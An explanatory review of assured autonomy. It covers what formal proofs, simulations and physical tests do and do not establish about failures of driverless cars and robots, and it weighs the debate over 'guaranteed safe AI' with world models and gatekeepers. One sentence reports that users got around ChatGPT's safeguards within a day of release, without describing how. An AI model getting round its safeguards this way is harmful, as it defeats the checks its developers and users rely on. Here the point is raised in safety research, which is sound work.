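# Failure cases in assured autonomy: what formal models and simulations capture and what they miss

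## What is assured autonomy, and what counts as a failure?

Assured autonomy is autonomy backed by evidence and argument that a system will behave acceptably in its intended conditions. The systems include driverless cars, drones, spacecraft, undersea vehicles and inspection robots. Engineers can seldom find out how safe such a machine is by deploying it and waiting to see whether it fails, so they rely heavily on models for evidence. They prove properties of a mathematical description of the machine, or they run its software in a simulated world. However, a model may describe what the engineers intended much better than it describes what goes wrong.

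### Autonomy and learned components

In *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems*, Leahy, Asgari and colleagues (2024) describe an autonomous system as one that works out for itself how to achieve the goals people set, with little human intervention and in surroundings that nobody can fully predict. A robot in an assembly plant may work alone, and even intelligently, but Leahy and colleagues call it automated rather than autonomous because the plant controls the conditions the robot meets, so engineers can predict its decisions.

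A car that must stop at least ten feet from any pedestrian it detects has no such protection. A camera or laser scanner records the scene, software identifies a person in the signal, a planner decides to brake, and the brakes slow the car. Engineers describe each of these steps in different terms, and Leahy and colleagues point out that it may be feasible to check one step but still hard to establish a claim about the whole chain.

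The step that picks out the person usually depends on a learning-enabled component, a part that gets its behaviour from data instead of from rules a programmer wrote. The term comes from *Assured Autonomy*, a programme page from DARPA, the US military's research agency, and covers both trained image classifiers and controllers that learn by trial and error. Neema (2017), in *Assured Autonomy*, a briefing for companies and universities that wanted to join the programme, compared two braking systems to show why such parts cause trouble. In the first, a driver presses the pedal and electronics pass the command to the brakes. Engineers can assure the safety of that system. In the second, a vision sensor, a neural network and an adaptive controller decide when to brake, and Neema judged that nobody at the time could assure its safety. The decision to brake is hard to assure because nobody has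 written down exactly what a pedestrian looks like.

### What assurance adds to testing

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, call a system assured when there are good reasons to believe that it will avoid certain harmful behaviours or show them very rarely, for instance no more than once in a million demands. Watching a car stop for a hundred pedestrians is not enough to justify that belief. Testing alone is impractical for the strictest targets. Bloomfield and Rushby estimate that testing for the failure rate regulators expect of airliners would take about 115,000 years of operation.

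Airliners nevertheless get certified, because engineers also examine the design. They work out what could go wrong, change the design to prevent it, and show why each critical part does its job. They then use testing to check that understanding. Bloomfield and Rushby think engineers cannot yet do this for neural networks, whose inner workings are produced by training on a limited set of examples and are hard to inspect in detail. They would rather surround a learned component with simpler guards that engineers can verify. They acknowledge a problem with this approach, which the pedestrian example illustrates. A guard that checks whether the road is clear must itself perceive the road, and perception is the task that required a learned component in the first place.

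Engineers write an assurance case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The top-level claim might be that a car stops for pedestrians reliably enough in city traffic. Narrower claims support it, covering how far away the car detects people, how quickly it decides to stop and how hard it brakes. Each of these rests on further claims or on evidence such as a proof, a set of simulations or a track test.

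### DARPA's programme and continual assurance

"Assured Autonomy" was a DARPA research programme managed by Neema, who presented it in August 2017. DARPA planned three phases of work from 2018 to 2022. According to DARPA, older safety standards assumed that a system had a human operator and stopped changing once it entered service. A car whose maker retrains its pedestrian detector every few months violates the second assumption.

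DARPA's answer was "continual assurance", in which engineers would assure a system provisionally at design time, then monitor, update and re-evaluate that assurance in operation as the system and its surroundings changed. In Neema's plan, tests and proofs about learned components would provide "conditional evidence", and monitors would check whether the conditions held while the system ran. Neema also listed illustrative targets, including a thousandfold cut in physical trials by the last phase, from a baseline of between 10,000 and 100,000.

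DARPA's *Progressing Towards Assuredly Safer Autonomous Systems* (2020) announced the first results, from an aircraft, a ground vehicle and an undersea vehicle. On the taxiway, a small test aircraft detected and steered around an obstacle, and it stopped when something obscured its camera. HRL Laboratories fitted an off-road military vehicle with a monitor that measured how far the vehicle's behaviour departed from the mathematical model behind its proofs. DARPA published no failure rates with these demonstrations. Neema said that important work remained before anyone could deploy the technology, including better coverage of hazardous scenarios.

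A wider group of researchers took up the phrase in workshops in October 2019 and February 2020. In their report, *Assured Autonomy* (2020), Topcu, Bliss and colleagues called assurance "context-dependent and not once and for all". A safety argument is useful only in the context its writers assumed, which includes the environment and the fault model (the list of faults the analysis considers). Topcu and colleagues therefore wanted engineers to give up the sequence "design, verify, and deploy" and keep checking their assumptions after deployment. *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (2020), a paper from the DARPA programme, gives one reason for this: further learning can invalidate an accepted assurance case.

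Researchers have continued to develop the idea since the programme ended. Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases*, use "continuous assurance" for a process that also covers software updates and other changes after deployment. So far, they have worked out only the design-time stage in detail.

Much of a car's context is its operational design domain, meaning the places, weather, speeds and traffic in which it is meant to work. A maker might restrict a car to mapped city streets in daylight and make no claims about how it performs in snow. Leahy and colleagues find the concept useful for roads, which are fairly orderly, but expect the domain to be harder to define for a robot that works in people's homes.

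### Faults, errors, failures and hazards

Engineers distinguish between faults, errors and failures, though people use the words almost interchangeably in everyday speech. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (2004), by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, gives the standard account. A fault is a defect or disturbance, an error is the wrong internal state it causes, and a failure is the wrong behaviour that results. For example, dirt on a self-driving car's camera lens is a fault. If the dirt leads the software to record an empty road where a person is standing, that record is an error. If the car then drives on, that is a failure.

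The chain can stop at any step. Dirt in a corner of the lens may never cause an error, in which case the fault stays dormant. A laser scanner may detect the person the camera missed, so the error never affects the braking. The number of faults is therefore a poor guide to the number of failures, and a model that includes the dirty lens may still be wrong about whether the car stops.

A failure mode is a way a component or function can fail. A car's pedestrian-braking function, for example, can fail by not braking at all, by braking too late or too weakly, or by braking hard for a shadow. These failure modes have different consequences, and engineers may be able to predict some better than others.

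Avižienis and colleagues describe two ways a service can fail. It may not meet its specification, or the specification may describe the system's purpose badly. Suppose a self-driving car's specification defines a pedestrian as a person on foot, and the car hits someone in a wheelchair. The car has failed, even though its software met the specification and could have been proved to do so.

A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to harm under some conditions. A car that passes a parked van too fast to stop for anyone stepping out from behind it is in a hazardous state, even if the pavement turns out to be empty. Failures and hazards only partly overlap. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a failed train that comes to a halt, which is a safe failure. They also stress that accidents in complex systems often arise from unexpected interactions among components that all work correctly.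 For example, the pedestrian detector might report people at the range its makers promised, and the planner might keep to its permitted speed, but that speed might be too high for the car to stop within that range. An engineer who examines the parts one by one will miss this fault because it lies in how the design combines them.

### Three sources of evidence

Formal verification uses mathematics to prove or disprove that a system meets a precise specification. For a machine as complicated as a car, engineers often have to verify a simplified model instead. Model checking, a common method, examines every sequence of events the model allows. Abeywickrama and colleagues applied it to a robot that patrols four points in a nuclear store, slows down when radiation passes one threshold and stops when it passes a higher one. For the car, an engineer might prove that it stops in time from every speed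 and distance in the model, if the detector reports the person and the brakes deliver their rated force. This result is a guarantee, meaning a property proved of a model, and it applies to a real street only if those assumptions hold there.

Simulation runs the car's software in a virtual street. An engineer can send a pedestrian out from behind a van thousands of times, at dusk or in rain, without putting anyone at risk. Leahy and colleagues recommend simulation particularly where the real action could do harm. Unlike a proof, simulations cover only some of the possible courses of events, however many are run. They must also resemble the real world closely, since a neural network may react differently to a virtual pedestrian than to a real one. The difference between what happens in a simulation and in the corresponding real situation is called the reality gap.

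Physical testing puts the actual car on a track or a public road, so testers don't have to model the tyres or the camera. Some of the test is often still artificial. On a track, for example, a dummy usually replaces the pedestrian. Physical tests are also slow and expensive, and they provide weak statistical evidence unless testers choose them carefully. Bloomfield and Rushby require testers to draw their tests at random from the conditions of actual use, so a week of dry afternoons on a track would not be enough. They also require testers to have a correct way of judging whether each test passed.

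Large projects combine the three. In the DARPA programme, HRL Laboratories used mathematical tools to look for situations where a learned component would behave unexpectedly, then simulated those situations to confirm the danger before moving to the physical vehicle. Regulators want a similar mixture. In June 2026 a United Nations forum approved the first global rules for fully automated driving. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), manufacturers will have to support their claims with simulation, track tests and real-world trials. They must also show that their virtual tools are credible and monitor their vehicles after deployment. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), a summary of one of the proposed texts, adds a requirement for a documented safety case, which is an assurance case about safety. UN News expected the rules to take effect within about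 a month, but a United Nations notice (2026) allows six months for objections before one of the texts, draft Regulation No. 185, counts as adopted.

### The claim in two forms

Neema's briefing described model-based assurance of conventional systems in well-understood surroundings as limited "only by the accuracy of models and test coverage", which are two separate concerns.

The first form of the claim is that a model contains only the behaviour its designers had in mind, so it misses failures from other causes. Leahy and colleagues make a similar argument. They say that nobody can model an unknown aspect of the environment, so designers fall back on their expectations. If every pedestrian in the simulator walks upright, no number of simulations will show how the car responds to a man kneeling in the road.

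Taken literally, this form of the claim is too strong, because designers choose what goes into a model but do not foresee everything that comes out of it. HRL's tools, for example, found unsafe situations by calculating from a model. The claim is defensible if it is limited to causes that nobody put into the model. Failures from such causes are often unanticipated, meaning that nobody had described that kind of failure beforehand. A rare failure, by contrast, is of a known kind but happens too seldom for ordinary testing to measure.

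Evidence for the first form of the claim has to come from cases. An investigator can find an accident's cause and check whether the hazard analysis or the simulator included it. One well-documented omission proves that omissions happen, but not what share of failures they account for. Accidents whose causes the engineers had already listed would count against any sweeping version of the claim.

The second form of the claim is that models predict failures less accurately than normal behaviour, even when they include those failures. For example, a simulator may include wet asphalt and predict an ordinary stop almost correctly, but misjudge a skid. Accident reports cannot settle this, because one bad prediction of a failure doesn't show how accurate the predictions of normal driving were. Testing it requires running the same situations in simulation and on the physical car, with enough ordinary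 stops and enough failures to compare the prediction errors in each group. An error can be false confidence, where the simulated car stops and the real one does not, or a false alarm, where the simulated car hits a pedestrian whom the real one would have avoided. If a simulator predicted collisions as accurately as ordinary stops, the second form would be wrong about that simulator, even if the first were right about it.

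## What does a proof about an autonomous system guarantee?

A proof about a driverless car starts from a model that leaves out nearly everything about the car. In *Formal Verification of End-to-End Learning in Cyber-Physical Systems*, Fulton, Hunt and colleagues (2020) give a teaching example of a car approaching a stop sign. Their model leaves out the camera, the tyres and the weather. It contains the car's position x, its speed v, the sign's position m, the braking rate b, the acceleration A, and the longest possible time ε between control decisions.

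### How the proof works

The engineer wants to prove that the car never passes the sign (x ≤ m), however long it drives and whatever it decides on the way. Checking cases one at a time would never finish, because position, speed and time can each take infinitely many values. Engineers instead look for an invariant, a statement that holds at the start and that nothing in the model can make false. For this car a good invariant is

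v² ≤ 2b(m − x)

A car braking at rate b from speed v travels v²/(2b) before it stops, so the invariant means the car still has room to stop.

Fulton and colleagues state the theorem and say that an engineer can prove it in a program called KeYmaera X. The reasoning needs only school mechanics. The theorem assumes that the invariant holds at the start, so it covers only cars that begin with enough room. At each decision after that, the car can either brake or accelerate.

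If it brakes, v² falls by 2b for every metre travelled, and 2b(m − x) falls by the same amount, so the invariant survives. If it accelerates for a time t, its speed rises to v + At and it covers vt + ½At². Putting those values into the invariant and rearranging gives the room the car must have had beforehand:

2b(m − x) ≥ v² + (A + b)(At² + 2vt)

The right-hand side grows with t, and the car may wait as long as ε for its next decision. The model therefore permits acceleration only when the inequality holds with t = ε. Under that rule neither option can break the invariant, so it still holds after any number of decisions. Since v² is never negative, the invariant implies that m − x is never negative either, so the car has not passed the sign.

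This argument holds no matter how the car chooses between the two options. A neural network can make the choice, provided that a simple guard blocks acceleration whenever the inequality fails. Several research groups have proposed such guards for controllers that learn by trial and error.

Model checking searches through a system's possible states instead of reasoning with formulas. *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (Wongpiromsarn, Ghasemi and colleagues, 2023) surveys methods in which engineers first reduce the system to a finite number of states. If some sequence of steps violates the specification, the search returns that sequence as a counterexample. If an engineer had made the acceleration rule too loose by a metre, the counterexample would be a series of decisions that ends with the car past the sign.

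An exhaustive search also covers combinations that nobody anticipated. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues describe a vehicle with three sensible parts. A planner drew the path, a safety system braked hard if the vehicle strayed from the path near an obstacle, and a steering controller limited how fast the wheels could turn at low speed. On a sharp turn beside a concrete barrier, the vehicle could not steer quickly enough and strayed. The safety system slowed it down, which limited the steering further, and the vehicle could stutter in the middle of an intersection. An analysis published in 2009 traced this to an unfortunate choice of parameters for the planned paths. A model that includes all three parts and those parameters also includes this failure.

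Writing a precise specification can expose conflicts between rules before anyone attempts a proof. Singapore's driving handbooks advise a one-metre gap when passing a parked vehicle, and they forbid crossing a solid double white line. If a vehicle is badly parked in a narrow lane beside such a line, an autonomous car may be unable to pass it without breaking one of the two rules.

### The transfer rule

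All of this concerns the model. Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, set out what it takes to carry a result over to the real machine. In words, their rule is

(the model satisfies the guarantee) and (the assumptions hold) ⇒ (the real system satisfies the guarantee)

The "model" here includes whatever engineers prepared beforehand, such as training data, and the "real system" includes its surroundings. An assumption links the two, such as that the images a car records on the road follow the same statistical pattern as the images its makers trained it on. Li and colleagues count a statement as an assumption only if it could turn out false, so "the environment behaves reasonably" does not qualify.

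Suppose a car travels at 12 m/s, about 43 km/h. It holds its speed for up to half a second before it reacts, then brakes at 6 m/s². With A = 0 and ε = 0.5, the condition from the proof reduces to a familiar sum of reaction distance and braking distance:

12 × 0.5 + 12²/(2 × 6) = 6 + 12 = 18 m

If a person is in the road 20 m ahead and the assumptions hold, the car stops 2 m short of the person. The table shows what happens when the assumptions fail.

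| Conditions | Delay before braking | Braking | Distance needed | Outcome with a person 20 m ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As assumed | 0.5 s | 6 m/s² | 18 m | Stops 2 m short |
| Wet road | 0.5 s | 4 m/s² | 24 m | Hits the person at about 20 km/h |
| Detection one second late | 1.5 s | 6 m/s² | 30 m | Hits the person at about 39 km/h |
| Wet road and late detection | 1.5 s | 4 m/s² | 36 m | Hits the person at about 41 km/h |

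The proof is correct in all of these cases, but it covers only cars that react within half a second and brake at 6 m/s². The cars in the last three rows do not meet these assumptions, so the rule does not apply to them. A broken assumption does not always lead to a failure. On the wet road, for example, the car would still stop for a person 30 m away.

The rule also requires a complete list of assumptions, which is harder than it looks. A person walking towards the car at 1.5 m/s covers almost 4 m in the 2.5 seconds the car takes to stop. If that person starts 18 m away, the car hits them even though it reacted on time and braked at full strength. Nobody listed the assumption that the obstacle stands still, because the model represents the obstacle as a fixed number, m. This is a small example of the first form of the claim, that a model misses failures whose causes nobody put into it.

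Fulton and colleagues name three assumptions behind most proofs of this kind, and all three fail for the car. The first is that the system already knows where the relevant objects are, but a real car has to work out m from images. The second is that engineers know every action that the other people and vehicles might take. The third is that the equations of motion predict the effects of each action accurately enough, which was false on the wet road. In *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems*, Luckcuck (2021) recommends wider use of proofs but still calls the operating environment arguably the biggest external challenge.

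### What published proofs assume

Li and colleagues also surveyed the assumptions that researchers write down. They took 104 papers published between 2014 and 2024, of which 43 were about verification, 36 about control and 25 about assurance during operation. They extracted 423 assumptions and 321 guarantees and tagged each by subject, sometimes with more than one tag. Their percentages are shares of the 637 assumption tags and the 496 guarantee tags.

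Modelling assumptions accounted for 53.8% of the assumption tags, and most of these concerned how a paper simplified its system or how faithful the resulting model was. Sensing and perception together made up 8.5%. Assumptions about faults and tampering, which serve as a fault model, made up less than 6%. Safety was the most common guarantee, at 27%, while resilience, meaning recovery from faults or graceful degradation after them, made up only 4%. Li and colleagues conclude that most of this research is about maintaining desired properties under nominal conditions, and much less is about what happens after something has gone wrong.

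The survey team was surprised by how seldom safety guarantees relied on assumptions about perception. Such assumptions made up a smaller share there than among guarantees of feasibility or performance, although a missed obstacle is an obvious way for a car to become dangerous. In the stopping example, detecting the obstacle a second late added twice as much distance as losing a third of the braking. Researchers can state assumptions about perception explicitly. In one surveyed paper, for example, the safety guarantee holds only if no more than a set number of measurements go missing within any stretch of a given length.

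The figures fit the claim that formal models describe intended behaviour better than failure, but they are weak evidence for it. The share of tags can mislead, since the roughly 54 tags for sensing and perception were enough for half of the papers to have one each. Li and colleagues also warn that their broad "abstraction" tag may include assumptions that belonged under sensing or perception. They looked for papers with explicit guarantees, which probably favoured modelling work over reports from deployed systems, and they excluded research on security and human-machine interaction.

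A count of papers cannot show whether an unstated assumption was false, or whether any machine failed because of it. Authors may omit an assumption for lack of space, and the engineers who build a product may record it elsewhere.

### Where verified software failed

Finding out what a proof guarantees requires looking for failures in systems that come with proofs. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) did this in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, which examined three research prototypes, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. In a distributed system, several computers hold copies of the same data and must keep them consistent despite crashes and lost messages. These prototypes are not autonomous machines, but they make a good test because their developers proved properties of the actual code, not just of a simplified design.

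Fonseca and colleagues found 16 bugs. They searched the protocols, the rules by which the computers coordinate, for more than eight months and found no mistakes there. Eleven of the bugs were in the shim layer, which connects the verified code to the network and the disk. According to their table, two more were in the specifications and three in the verification tools.

The shim-layer bugs came from ordinary mistakes about the system's environment. Verdi's server crashed when a single network read returned only part of a request, because its code treated every read as a complete request. The same server cleared its old saved copy of the data before it had safely written the new one, so a crash between the two steps lost the data. In one case, the crash occurred in code generated from verified code. It ran out of stack memory when one computer had fallen more than 500,000 requests behind the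 others, and the proof had not covered memory use.

The other bugs undermined the proofs themselves. The researchers changed seven lines of IronFleet to disable the code that discards duplicate requests, and the program still passed verification. The developers replied that they had known of this gap in the specification and that their definition of correctness did not include the missing property. IronFleet also came with a tool that misread the output when the underlying prover crashed, and then reported success for any program, even one that asserted something false.

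Most of these bugs fit the transfer rule closely, because the property held for the verified code but an assumption about something next to that code was false. The study also provides evidence in favour of proofs. Fonseca and colleagues found 12 protocol bugs in one year of bug reports for four unverified distributed systems. They decline to compare the totals because the unverified systems were much larger and had far more users. In *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, a message to a system-safety mailing list, Jones (2017) objected that the proper comparison is with systems checked by other techniques using the same resources. The study includes no such comparison, and its three prototypes and 16 bugs are too few to show how common these problems are.

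A proof does help in choosing where to test. Fonseca and colleagues built tests aimed at the edges of the verified code, and these detect 13 of the 16 bugs. Since they designed the tests after finding those bugs, the figure doesn't show how well the tests would find new ones. More recently, Antithesis, a company that sells software testing, similarly argued in *Finding bugs in Raft implementations* that a program built from a formally specified protocol is only as sound as its programmers' assumptions.

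A car's verified controller depends on much more outside the proof than a server's verified software does, including brakes, lenses and people in the street. Engineers have no documentation that specifies how pedestrians will behave.

### Can a wrong model still be safe?

Jha, Rushby and Shankar (2022) argue in *Model-Centered Assurance For Autonomous Systems* that the model a car builds of its surroundings as it drives need only be "safely approximate", not accurate. Any behaviour that looks safe in the model must be safe in the world, but the model may err on the side of caution by making a safe behaviour look unsafe.

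The idea works well for braking. An engineer who does not know how wet the road will be can redo the calculation with braking of 4 m/s² and a delay of 1.5 seconds. The car must then keep 36 m clear, which is enough in every row of the table. Allowing for a person who walks towards the car adds a few metres. The car will sometimes slow down unnecessarily, but the engineer is less likely to rely on a guarantee that does not hold. With only 18 m of clear road, a car that plans for the worst row has to slow to about 27 km/h, where the original calculation allowed 43 km/h.

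Worst-case assumptions work for braking and delay because weaker brakes and longer delays are always worse, so everybody knows which values are cautious. Perception is harder because the model can leave out the object that matters, and a safety margin around people can't protect someone the model omits. A car would hardly move if it avoided this problem by treating every shadow as a pedestrian.

Jha and colleagues illustrate the problem with the 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, where an Uber test car killed a pedestrian crossing the road with a bicycle. The car's radar detected the victim 5.6 seconds before the impact. Over the next few seconds, the software labelled the victim a vehicle, then "other", and switched between the two several times before changing the label to a bicycle, then "unknown", then a bicycle again. A cautious model seems to have been possible, because the sensors had found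 an object and the software could have allowed for the chance that the object, whatever it was, would enter the car's path.

Their remedy is to run perception in both directions, so that the car also uses its current model to predict its next sensor readings. If the readings differ greatly from the prediction, the car treats this as a sign that something is wrong. It can then rely less on a sensor, increase the uncertainty in the model, or move to a safer position. The model can also include things the car cannot see. If a truck blocks the view, the software adds a possible car behind it, which rules out some manoeuvres until the view clears.

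Checking perception against predictions catches inconsistent perception, but it can miss perception that is consistently wrong. Jha and colleagues give the example of a system that is blind to red cars. It neither predicts nor sees them, so there is no prediction error, and it drives into one. Their argument therefore assumes that no such systematic fault exists and that different classes of sensor fail independently. To support the first assumption, they propose to start from a known simulated world, have the perception software build a model of it, and compare the model with the original, repeating this millions of times. The value of this test depends on how closely simulated perception matches real perception, which has to be measured.

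So the reply works where engineers can bound the error. For perception, it replaces the assumption that the model is accurate with others that are easier to test but can still fail. Jha et al. and Fulton et al. both want the car to keep checking such assumptions while it drives.

### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes extending this approach to AI systems in general. Developers would equip a system with a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect its surroundings. The safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. The verifier produces a proof that the system meets the specification in the world model, or at least an upper limit on the probability that it does not.

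They think that testing cannot do this job for powerful systems. ChatGPT's developers evaluated it for months, and users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. The proposed world model should also err on the side of safety by covering every future effect that matters to the specification and, where feasible, overestimating the range of what might happen. Nobody can predict people's behaviour exactly, so the model can allow a set of behaviours, and the verifier must then prove safety for each of them.

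Most doubts concern the world model. Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) argues that we have nothing close to complete symbolic rules for physics, chemistry and biology. Dickson adds that even with such rules, it would be very difficult to obtain models and starting data accurate enough for strong guarantees. The speaker in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk hosted by FAR.AI, said that one kind of proposal would require the equivalent of a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

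Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that engineers can write adequate models of the world economy or of human users by hand. They expect to need machine learning for these, although many learned models give wrong predictions with high confidence in new situations. They also accept that a perfect model of physics would not be enough, because whether a molecule is poisonous depends on facts about human cells that nobody can deduce from physical laws.

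They have three answers to the charge that the world is too complex to model. The first is that a guarantee can account for the chance that the model is wrong. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step (ε is now a probability, not a time), a property proved over n steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. Suppose that ε is one in a million and that a controller makes ten decisions a second. After an hour, or 36,000 steps, the guaranteed probability has dropped to about 96.5%. That is far too low for a car, and the one-in-a-million figure still needs evidence from outside the proof. It is hard to see what that evidence would be for kinds of failure that nobody has described.

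The second answer is that accurate world models must be possible because an AI system could not reliably carry out complicated plans without one. But such a system only needs a model that is right about the plans it chooses, while a safety proof needs one that is right about everything the system might do. People would also have to be able to inspect the model, and Dalrymple and colleagues themselves suspect that inspectable models of human behaviour cannot be highly accurate.

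Proponents' last answer to the sceptics is that every approach to safety rests on beliefs about the world, and that a world model at least makes those beliefs explicit. This is true and a good reason to write models, but it does not make the resulting guarantees strong, and their strength is what the sceptics dispute.

In a discussion of *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* on the forum LessWrong, Omohundro, one of the co-authors, argued instead that nobody needs to verify arbitrary systems, because engineers can design systems to be verifiable. He said his own focus was on infrastructure, such as software without security holes and hardware that does not leak secrets. One commenter agreed that a proof can show that a program never runs two motors in opposite directions at once, but could not see how anyone would specify that a program will never trigger an unknown bug in somebody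 else's server, since that requires describing everything the program might harm.

The talk *Provably Safe AI*, also hosted by FAR.AI, describes how researchers extracted readable code from a neural network trained to add numbers, then proved that the code adds all numbers correctly. The speaker called this a toy example, and then proposed that the law should forbid artificial general intelligence without quantitative safety bounds. Addition has an exact definition and does not depend on an environment. The sceptical speaker at FAR.AI also favours verified software, but denies that it can replace other work on AI safety. The two sides disagree most about systems that act among people and other living things, such as driverless cars.

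The British research agency ARIA set out to try the idea in its Safeguarded AI programme, which Dalrymple directs. According to ARIA's *TA2 Phase 1 Programme Solicitation Call* (2025), the £59 million programme would build a "gatekeeper", with a formal world model and safety specifications for a particular field, to limit the risks from other AI systems. In November ARIA (2025) announced a change of course, and its *Safeguarded AI* web page now lists that part of the programme as cancelled. The agency said that frontier AI had advanced faster than it expected and that its conviction in the programme's vision had not changed, so the cancellation is not evidence that adequate world models are impossible. The money now goes towards mathematical tools that any AI system could use. One question for that work, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI Programme Thesis v2*, is how to widen the range of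 systems that people can formally model.

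## Do failures in simulation match failures in the real world?

A simulator is a model, so its results, like those of a proof, apply to the real world only if its assumptions hold. Engineers can check those results directly by running the same situation in the simulator and on the physical machine. Each pair of runs has one of four outcomes.

| | Real system fails | Real system does not fail |
|---|---|---|
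| Simulated system fails | Correct warning | False alarm |
| Simulated system does not fail | False confidence | Correct reassurance |

*The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) explains why false confidence and false alarms both matter. Simulation tests can miss a real failure, or they can lead engineers to spend time on a defect that exists only in the simulator.

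The rows of the table show how often the simulator's predictions were right, for example how many of the simulated failures also happened in reality. The columns show how many of the real failures the simulator predicted. The same simulator can do well on one measure and badly on the other.

### A car and a hesitating pedestrian

In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), Fremont, Kim and colleagues reported an early comparison between simulation and a full-size car. They built a detailed virtual copy of part of GoMentum Station, a test site in California. In the simulation, a car running Apollo, an open-source driving program, turned right at a junction while a pedestrian started to cross, hesitated and then walked on. The cases varied in how long the pedestrian waited before setting off, how far they walked before hesitating, and how long they hesitated. A case counted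 as unsafe if the centre of the car came within 2.5 m of the centre of the pedestrian.

Fremont and colleagues simulated 1,294 cases, and 2% of them were unsafe. They chose seven cases to test on a track. In simulation, two of these were unsafe, three were safe but close to unsafe cases, and two were safe and surrounded by other safe cases. The researchers ran the seven cases a total of 23 times, using a Lincoln MKZ and a dummy that a motorised platform pulled across the road.

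| | Unsafe on the track | Safe on the track |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe in simulation | 5 | 3 |
| Safe in simulation | 1 | 14 |

Predictions of failure were correct in 5 of 8 runs (62.5%), and predictions of success in 14 of 15 (93%). With so few runs, these percentages are very uncertain. The exact 95% binomial intervals are 24% to 91% for predicted failures and 68% to 99.8% for predicted successes. If both kinds of prediction were equally reliable, a difference this large would still occur by chance about one time in ten. These calculations also understate the uncertainty, because they treat the 23 runs as independent when they are repeats of seven cases.

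The simulation was still informative, because cases that were unsafe in simulation were unsafe on the track far more often than the others. One of them ended in a collision, after the car braked and then repeatedly inched forward while the dummy hesitated. When Fremont and colleagues replayed the data from that run, they found that Apollo had failed to detect the pedestrian for at least a second. They attributed four of the other five unsafe runs to planning, because the software kept switching between yielding to the pedestrian and overtaking. In the fifth, Apollo wrongly predicted that the pedestrian would walk around the car.

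The one instance of false confidence came from a case close to unsafe ones. In simulation the car stayed at least 5.85 m from the pedestrian. On the track it stayed 5.73 m and 6.36 m away in two runs, but came within 1.94 m in another. In another case the smallest distance ranged from 3.4 m to 14.4 m over five runs. Not all of this variation was due to the simulator, since someone started the dummy by hand when a countdown ended.

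### A rover with noise in its camera images

A recent experiment with a small wheeled robot points to the opposite conclusion. *Generalizable Robustness Testing of DNN-Based Robotic Navigation Systems via XAI-Guided Search* (Sohail, Illaramendi and Arrieta, 2026) used a LeoRover that follows a track marked with coloured tape. A neural network turns each camera image into a speed and a rate of turn. The researchers added random noise to up to ten small circles covering less than 10% of the image in total. A search program looked for noise patterns that disturbed the steering as much as possible while changing few pixels.

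They tried 600 of these patterns in simulation and 60 of them on the real rover. Of those 60, 30 had driven the simulated rover off the track and 30 had not.

| | Real rover leaves the track | Real rover stays on |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated rover leaves the track | 58 | 3 |
| Simulated rover stays on | 28 | 31 |

Here, 58 of the 61 predicted failures (95%) were correct, but only 31 of the 59 predicted successes (53%) were.

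The table holds 120 comparisons but only 60 physical runs, because Sohail and colleagues ran each pattern once on the real rover and twice in the simulator, then counted each simulator run as a separate prediction. Halving the counts to correct for this gives roughly 29 correct out of 30 for predicted failures and 16 out of 30 for predicted successes, with exact confidence intervals of 83% to 99.9% and 34% to 72%. The intervals do not overlap, so the difference in accuracy remains after the correction.

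The simulator may not have caused all of the missed failures. The simulated track was a large oval with long straights, while the real one was U-shaped with tighter turns. Sohail and colleagues chose different shapes to test whether their noise patterns worked on more than one layout. They attribute the real rover's earlier failures to the tighter track, which may also explain why it failed more often. The real track was not too hard in itself, since the rover had to complete two noise-free laps after every recharge. But the 53% reflects both the change of track and the move from simulation to reality.

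### Which part of the simulation is wrong?

A table of right and wrong predictions doesn't show why the wrong ones were wrong. In their survey, Lambertenghi and colleagues divide a driving test into six components, each of which may be real or simulated:

- the scenario, meaning the road and the conditions;
- the actors, such as other vehicles and pedestrians;
- perception, meaning the sensors and the data they deliver;
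- localization, the vehicle's estimate of its own position;
- actuation, meaning steering, throttle, brakes and the motion that results;
- the on-board computer and driving software.

Fremont and colleagues suspected several causes of the reality gap. GPS errors could have shifted the car's starting point, the simulated laser scanner may have returned fewer points than the real one, and Apollo ran on different computers in the car and in the laboratory. The simulated car also turned more sharply than the real one, possibly because the simulator misjudged the effect of a slight uphill slope.

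Researchers can look for the cause of a mismatch between simulation and reality by replacing simulated components with real ones and seeing when the result changes. *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco, 2025) used this method to test two driving systems with a model car on indoor tracks with obstacles. The modular system detected obstacles with a depth sensor, planned a path around them and followed it. The end-to-end system was a single neural network, trained on nearly 180,000 real images, that turned camera images directly into driving commands.

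Each system drove in ordinary simulation, in reality, and in two mixtures of them. In vehicle-in-the-loop testing, the physical car moved but its software received simulated sensor data. In mixed reality, the software received real sensor data with virtual objects drawn into it. Neither system failed any test on an easy layout. The table gives the failures on a harder layout in the same room, and in a second room that the end-to-end system had not seen in training.

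| System and setting | Reality | Simulation | Real car, simulated sensors | Mixed reality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modular, harder layout | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| End-to-end, harder layout | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Modular, second room | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | not run | 0 of 3 |
| End-to-end, second room | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | not run | 3 of 3 |

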